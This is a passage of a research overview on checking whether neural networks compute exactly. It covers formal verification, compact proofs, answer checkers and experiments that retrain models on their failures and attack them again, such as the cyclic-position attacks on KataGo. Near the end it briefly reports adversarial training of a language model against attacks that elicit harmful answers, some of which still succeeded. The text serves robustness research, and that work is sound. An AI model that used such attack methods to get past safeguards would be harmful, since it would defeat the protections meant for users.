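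The time needed to check every input grows very quickly with the length of the input. There are 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers, and the same network would need about 585,000 years to process them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about five more bits in each number in the same time.

Exhaustive checking can still cover long inputs if the task breaks into a small set of steps, as in Schuurmans and colleagues' test of the universal Turing machine.

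### Formal verification

*Formal verification* is an attempt to prove that a network has a property for all inputs without running each one. For a network that compares two numbers, the property would be that it answers yes exactly when the left number is at least as large as the right. A verifier must either find an input that violates the property or prove that none exists. Most attacks can't provide such a proof, so a violation may still exist when they find none.

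Many networks consist of units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Once we know which units are passing on their values, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to analyse. But a network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns of active and inactive units. Verifiers save work by ruling out many patterns at once.

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) report in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that verification is usually hard, even for simple input-output properties. Such problems can be *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for all of them would also solve every satisfiability problem quickly. This result does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis does not affect it. The result also does not show that any particular network is hard to verify.

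At the time of the survey, verifiers handled only small networks or gave approximate bounds. György and colleagues think verification is especially difficult for reasoning in ordinary language, where the same statement can take many forms. They suggest asking models to answer in a fixed format and designing learning methods that produce networks easier to certify.

Much verification work also concerns a weaker property than exactness, that the network's answer stays the same when an input changes slightly. A comparison network could have this property around a million tested inputs and still be wrong about ties.

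Huang and colleagues describe testing for *coverage* as a less demanding alternative. The tester chooses inputs that exercise as much of the network's internal behaviour as possible, in the hope that fewer faults will remain hidden. But even full coverage doesn't guarantee that there are no faults. For instance, ordinary pairs of numbers might activate every unit in a network, so a tester could reach full coverage without testing a tie.

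### Proofs based on how a network works

A proof can be much shorter if it uses an understanding of what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all. The networks were correct on 99.92 percent of them on average, which means about 13,000 wrong answers per network.

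Gross and colleagues analysed the weights and found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so for the input 63, 62, 62, 62, the largest number gets only about 53 percent of the attention. Copying was also less reliable for numbers below about 7, which could cause errors when all four numbers are that small. Only about one random input in 7,000 has four such numbers, so an attacker would benefit from knowing about this weakness.

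The researchers then used this understanding to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. One proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. If a network is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them, so the proof doesn't need to check the mixed inputs separately. Shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

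| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92 |
| Check the simpler inputs | About 34 million | 95.3 |
| Also approximate parts of the network | About 2 million | 70.2 |

The proof by simpler inputs takes about 4 million times less calculation than running every input and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 points. All the guarantees concern the same networks, so a lower one means that the proof could not rule out an error on more inputs, not that the networks make more errors. Small errors in different parts of a network mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for them adding up unless someone can explain why they don't. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to extending the method.

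*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging accounts of how networks work, uses compact proofs and treats a tighter guarantee as a sign of a more faithful explanation. Establishing exactness is a different purpose, and it requires the guarantee to reach 100 percent.

The arithmetic networks of Back de Luca and colleagues and of Papazov and colleagues, described earlier, come closer to that standard because the researchers chose the training method with a proof in mind. But a proof about a trained network covers only one set of weights. György and colleagues cite 2023 work on a transformer whose initial weights solved a type of logic problem exactly. Further training on examples of the same problem, with standard next-token prediction, could destroy that exactness.

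### Checking the answers instead

A developer who cannot prove that a model is exact may still be able to check each of its answers. If a checking program accepts only correct answers, the system never gives a wrong one, however unreliable the model is. The proof checker Lean checks mathematical proofs this way, and an integral can be checked by differentiating it. Checking answers is probably the strongest practical response to the demand for exactness, because it requires no understanding of the network and still works when the developer replaces the model.

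Checking each of the model's answers works best when an answer is easier to check than to find, as with an assignment that satisfies a logical formula. Confirming that a route is the shortest possible is much harder, because the checker has to rule out every shorter one. For a sum, the simplest check is to add the numbers again with a calculator, which makes the model unnecessary.

Errors in informal proofs can go unnoticed without a checker. In October 2026, a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models, Retraction Watch reported that month. A proof checker would reject a formal proof with an invalid step of this kind, but it would accept a valid proof of a statement that had the wrong sign.

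The same problem arises whenever a model translates a question into formal language. György and colleagues cite a system from early 2025 that translated fewer than half of the unfamiliar problems correctly. If a prover succeeded equally often on the correct and incorrect translations, more than half of the certified answers to those problems would answer a different question. A person can often catch a bad translation by reading the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. György and colleagues add that outside mathematics, models may have few example translations to learn from, and that a formal language designed by people may not suit the problem.

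Where no formal checker exists, a developer can train a second model to judge the first one's answers. An attacker would then have to search for inputs that defeat both. Suppose the first model gets 1 in 1,000 answers wrong and the second accepts 1 in 100 wrong answers. If their errors are independent, 1 answer in 100,000 will be wrong and still be accepted. But inputs that make one model fail often make others fail too, so the second model may be most likely to accept the mistakes that the first one makes.

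Even with a perfect checker, a model with a fault on a certain type of problem may produce one rejected answer after another and leave the user with none. This wastes a mathematician's time, but for a system that has to act within a second, having no answer may be as bad as having a wrong one.

Each check also tests the model on a question that someone really asked. If a reliable checker accepts the first answer to each of 100,000 such questions, the 3/n rule puts the model's failure rate below 3 in 100,000, provided the questions are independent draws from ordinary use. Jones and colleagues likewise suggest applying their forecasts to a system already in use, where new questions would show whether the trend still holds.

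## Experiments that retrain a model on its failures and attack it again

After a search finds failing examples, the developer can add them to the training data with their reference answers and train the model further. The model will usually get those examples right afterwards, whether it has learned the rule or only those examples and others like them. To tell which, a tester has to attack the retrained model again, preferably with a new attacker trained against it.

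### Why rerunning the old failures is not enough

Take the network that gives the wrong answer whenever two 16-bit numbers are equal. Suppose that an attacker only ever tries ties between numbers below 1,000, and that the developer retrains the network on 100 of them. The network could come out of this in several ways:

| What the network learned | The 100 old failing examples | New ties from the old attacker | A new attacker |
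|---|---|---|---|
| Those 100 ties by heart | All right | 90 percent wrong | Can find failures |
| The right answer for ties below 1,000 | All right | All right | Can find failures from 1,000 upwards |
| The rule | All right | All right | Finds nothing |

The network in every row scores perfectly on the old failing examples. Running the old attacker again exposes the network that memorised its examples, but only an attacker that can search elsewhere can expose the one that learned about small numbers. The Neural GPU resembled the network in the middle row, because training it on long carries only raised the carry length at which it failed. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine learning, describes the same pattern in image recognition. Training on images from one-step attacks protected networks against those attacks, and researchers then developed multi-step attacks.

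The new attacker needs at least as large a budget as the old one, or a lower success rate may only reflect a weaker search. The experiment also needs a comparison model that gets the same amount of extra training on ordinary examples, because more training of any kind may reduce errors.

### Retraining on edited logic puzzles

Gaskell and colleagues retrained their target networks on puzzles edited by LAVA, their trained attacker. They added the edited puzzles to the original ones and continued training on both. The table shows accuracy in percent:

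| Target network | Edited puzzles, before | Edited puzzles, after | Ordinary puzzles, before | Ordinary puzzles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large RoBERTa | 71.4 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Medium RoBERTa | 69.9 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 98.6 |
| Small RoBERTa | 47.5 | 85.4 | 75.7 | 89.1 |

The large network got 71.4 percent of the edited puzzles right before retraining, because they include the puzzles on which the attack had failed. After retraining, it still got about 3 percent wrong, or more than 600 of the 20,192 test puzzles, so it was not exact even on the old attacker's edits.

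Gaskell and colleagues' result shows that the retrained networks learned to handle the kinds of edit LAVA had been making. They do not report training a new attacker against these networks, so the result does not show how easily one could find other failures. Other failures probably remained, because LAVA cannot write the rules about "someone" that had also confused the large network.

The paper also doesn't say whether the retraining data included edited versions of the test puzzles. If it did, memorisation could account for part of the gain. There was also no comparison network given additional ordinary training. The small network improved by 13 points on ordinary puzzles, which suggests that it benefited from more training in general.

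### Retraining NeuroSAT

Geisler and colleagues did include a comparison network when they retrained NeuroSAT, the network that judges whether logical formulas are satisfiable. After the usual 60 passes through the training data, they trained it for ten more, with the gradient attack editing 5 percent of the formulas. The comparison network learned from 10 percent more ordinary formulas instead. The table gives the percentage of formulas that each network classified correctly:

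| Test formulas | Original | Extra ordinary formulas | Retrained on attacked formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 variables, unaltered | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 10 to 40 variables, random edits | 86.4 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| 10 to 40 variables, attacked | 50.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| 50 to 100 variables, attacked | 39.4 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
| 100 to 300 variables, unaltered | 64.4 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| UNI3SAT, a public collection | 86.0 | 85.1 | 86.9 |
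| SATLIB, a public collection | 66.1 | 66.2 | 63.7 |

Adding more ordinary formulas made almost no difference, so the four-point gain under attack probably came from the attacked formulas. The drop on SATLIB may be due to chance, because the paper gives error margins of about 3 points for the original network's score and 2 points for the retrained network's.

The main text does not specify whether the researchers ran a new attack on the retrained network. If they reused formulas made for the original network, a new attack would probably lower the score below 54.0 percent. Even 54.0 percent is little better than guessing, since half of the formulas are satisfiable.

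The retraining was also fairly mild. Geisler and colleagues changed at most 1 percent of the literals in satisfiable formulas during retraining, compared with 5 percent in their main attack, because severe edits harmed NeuroSAT's performance. They suspect that the network lacks the capacity to do much better. If so, no choice of examples could teach it the rule, and its poor result is little evidence of whether retraining could work on a larger network.

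### How an attacker learned to beat KataGo

Researchers have attacked and retrained KataGo, a free program that plays Go far better than any person, over many more rounds. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

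KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses both to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but had no access to its weights or gradients. The training worked as follows:

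1. The attacker is also a network with a search. It starts from random weights and plays whole games against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. When it looks ahead, it uses its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. It begins against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version or to one that searches more.

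The first attacker made KataGo end the game too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones can't avoid capture. KataGo passed before removing such stones, and the attacker then passed too and won on points. This attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search.

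The researchers then patched KataGo with a fixed rule that prevents it from passing when doing so could still change the result. The old attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, which exposed a weakness that the old attacker had not. The new attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It still won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

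This attacker also won 97.3 percent of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

### The cyclic position

The new attacker wins by building a cyclic position. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones form a closed ring, which the attacker surrounds from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

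The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The weakness covers a whole family of positions, since a person can learn it and exploit it in new games. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

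### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new attackers against each of them.

In December 2022, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from cyclic positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the retrained program, and it won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues repeated the experiment on KataGo versions from December 2023 and May 2024.

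Another defence consisted of nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo, starting from a 2022 version, trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the latest KataGo. The attacker was the opponent in 18 percent of KataGo's training games, a much larger share than in the official training.

The remaining defence changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety locally, and so misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch to test this. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits per move, it plays at the level of top human players.

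| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, December 2023 | New, "gift" attack | 512 | 91 |
| Retrained, December 2023 | New, cyclic | 4,096 | 65 |
| Retrained, December 2023 | New, cyclic | 65,536 | 27 |
| Retrained, May 2024 | New, cyclic | 4,096 | 75 |
| Retrained, May 2024 | New, cyclic | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 4,096 | 59 |
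| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| After nine rounds | New, from an early checkpoint | 512 | 81 |
| Transformer | Original, cyclic | 512 | 2.5 |
| Transformer | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78 |

Results against an old attacker can be misleading. The transformer lost only 2.5 percent of games to the original attacker but 78 percent to a version trained against it, even though the transformer searched 128 times as much in those games. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. They suspect the cause is KataGo's training method, in which the program plays mostly against itself and may never explore positions of this kind.

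### What KataGo learned from its defeats

In the nine-round experiment, the retrained KataGo usually beat every attacker it had already met, as long as it had at least 16 visits per move. The attackers that beat it built cyclic positions that differed slightly in the ring's size, its location or the group inside it. These differences are minor to a person, and the same simple defence works every time. KataGo therefore seems to have learned to handle the versions in its training games without learning that, in general, an enclosed ring can be captured.

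The result from one of the new attackers supports this reading. The researchers started it from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack and trained it only against the final version of KataGo, and it still learned a cyclic attack.

Wang and colleagues compared the internal signals of the original network and an officially retrained one on a board with a ring. The differences were much like the changes caused by altering a single stone so that the ring was no longer closed. This suggests that the retraining affected a part of the network involved in the weakness, although it did not remove the weakness.

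The "gift" attack exploits a different fault. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The network's input marks the moves this rule forbids, so the network had the information but failed to use it, as the chess models often did.

Retraining made attacks harder but not impossible. The attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won 4 percent at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as retraining KataGo. On their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers report that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. They think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually produce a full defence. Tseng and colleagues propose looking for ways to generate such attacks with less computing.

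The nine rounds of retraining also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the original beat the retrained one in 66 percent of games. By contrast, LAVA's edited puzzles improved the networks on ordinary puzzles as well, which fits the view of Geisler and colleagues that problems with exact answers require no trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance.

### Go results since 2024

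In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. The original cyclic attacker then played 720 games against each network, from 24 positions that already contained a ring. It won 70.4 percent of its games against the convolutional network and 23.9 percent against the mixed one.

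Mixing the layers clearly helped against the old attack, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network. Further training sharply raised the original attacker's success against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, so a new attacker could probably achieve a success rate well above 23.9 percent against Ju and colleagues' network.

According to the project's website, KataGo's official training began switching to transformers in August 2026, after a July release of transformers that were stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. The announcements do not mention cyclic positions, and there seems to be no published attack on the new networks. They are much stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked, which might make them harder to beat. But strength in ordinary games is poor evidence that the weakness has gone, because the KataGo of 2022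 was already superhuman when the cyclic attack beat it.

### How far Go bears on exact reasoning

Go has exact rules, and KataGo follows them even when it loses. It is judged on whether it wins, and nobody can calculate the best move in most positions, so most moves can't be checked against a known correct answer. Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo must have weaknesses because Go is too complex to play perfectly, so a loss to a stronger player would reveal nothing new.

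The cyclic defeats are more informative because the attacker is weak and the mistake is plain. Whether the attacker can capture the ring has a definite answer that an amateur can work out. When KataGo's network still outputs a 99 percent chance of winning after the ring is beyond saving, its estimate is wrong in much the same way as a wrong answer to a logic puzzle. Tseng and colleagues call a program *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in its games and reliably do substantially better, and none of the defended versions met this standard.

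There are two reasons to expect retraining to work better on sums and logic puzzles than on Go. First, KataGo learns from the results of games, and a defeat doesn't show which of a few hundred moves was the mistake. A network that gets a sum wrong can be trained on the right answer, and even on the right carry in every column. Second, a network can represent a short procedure that solves every sum, whereas no such procedure is known for Go. Repeated failures to repair KataGo are therefore weak evidence that retraining could not make an adder exact. They are better evidence that a repair should be tested against a new attacker, because each defence looked successful against the original attacker but failed against a new one.

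In a similar experiment on harmful requests, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model against an attacker. The trained model resisted newly generated attacks much better than the original model did, but 7 to 25 percent still succeeded. Obadinma and Zhu's attack on planners would be well suited to a similar experiment on reasoning. A developer could retrain a planner on the renamed problems it had failed, then train a new attacker to find names that make the retrained planner fail. The solver would check both sets of problems, so faulty reference answers could not explain any remaining failures.
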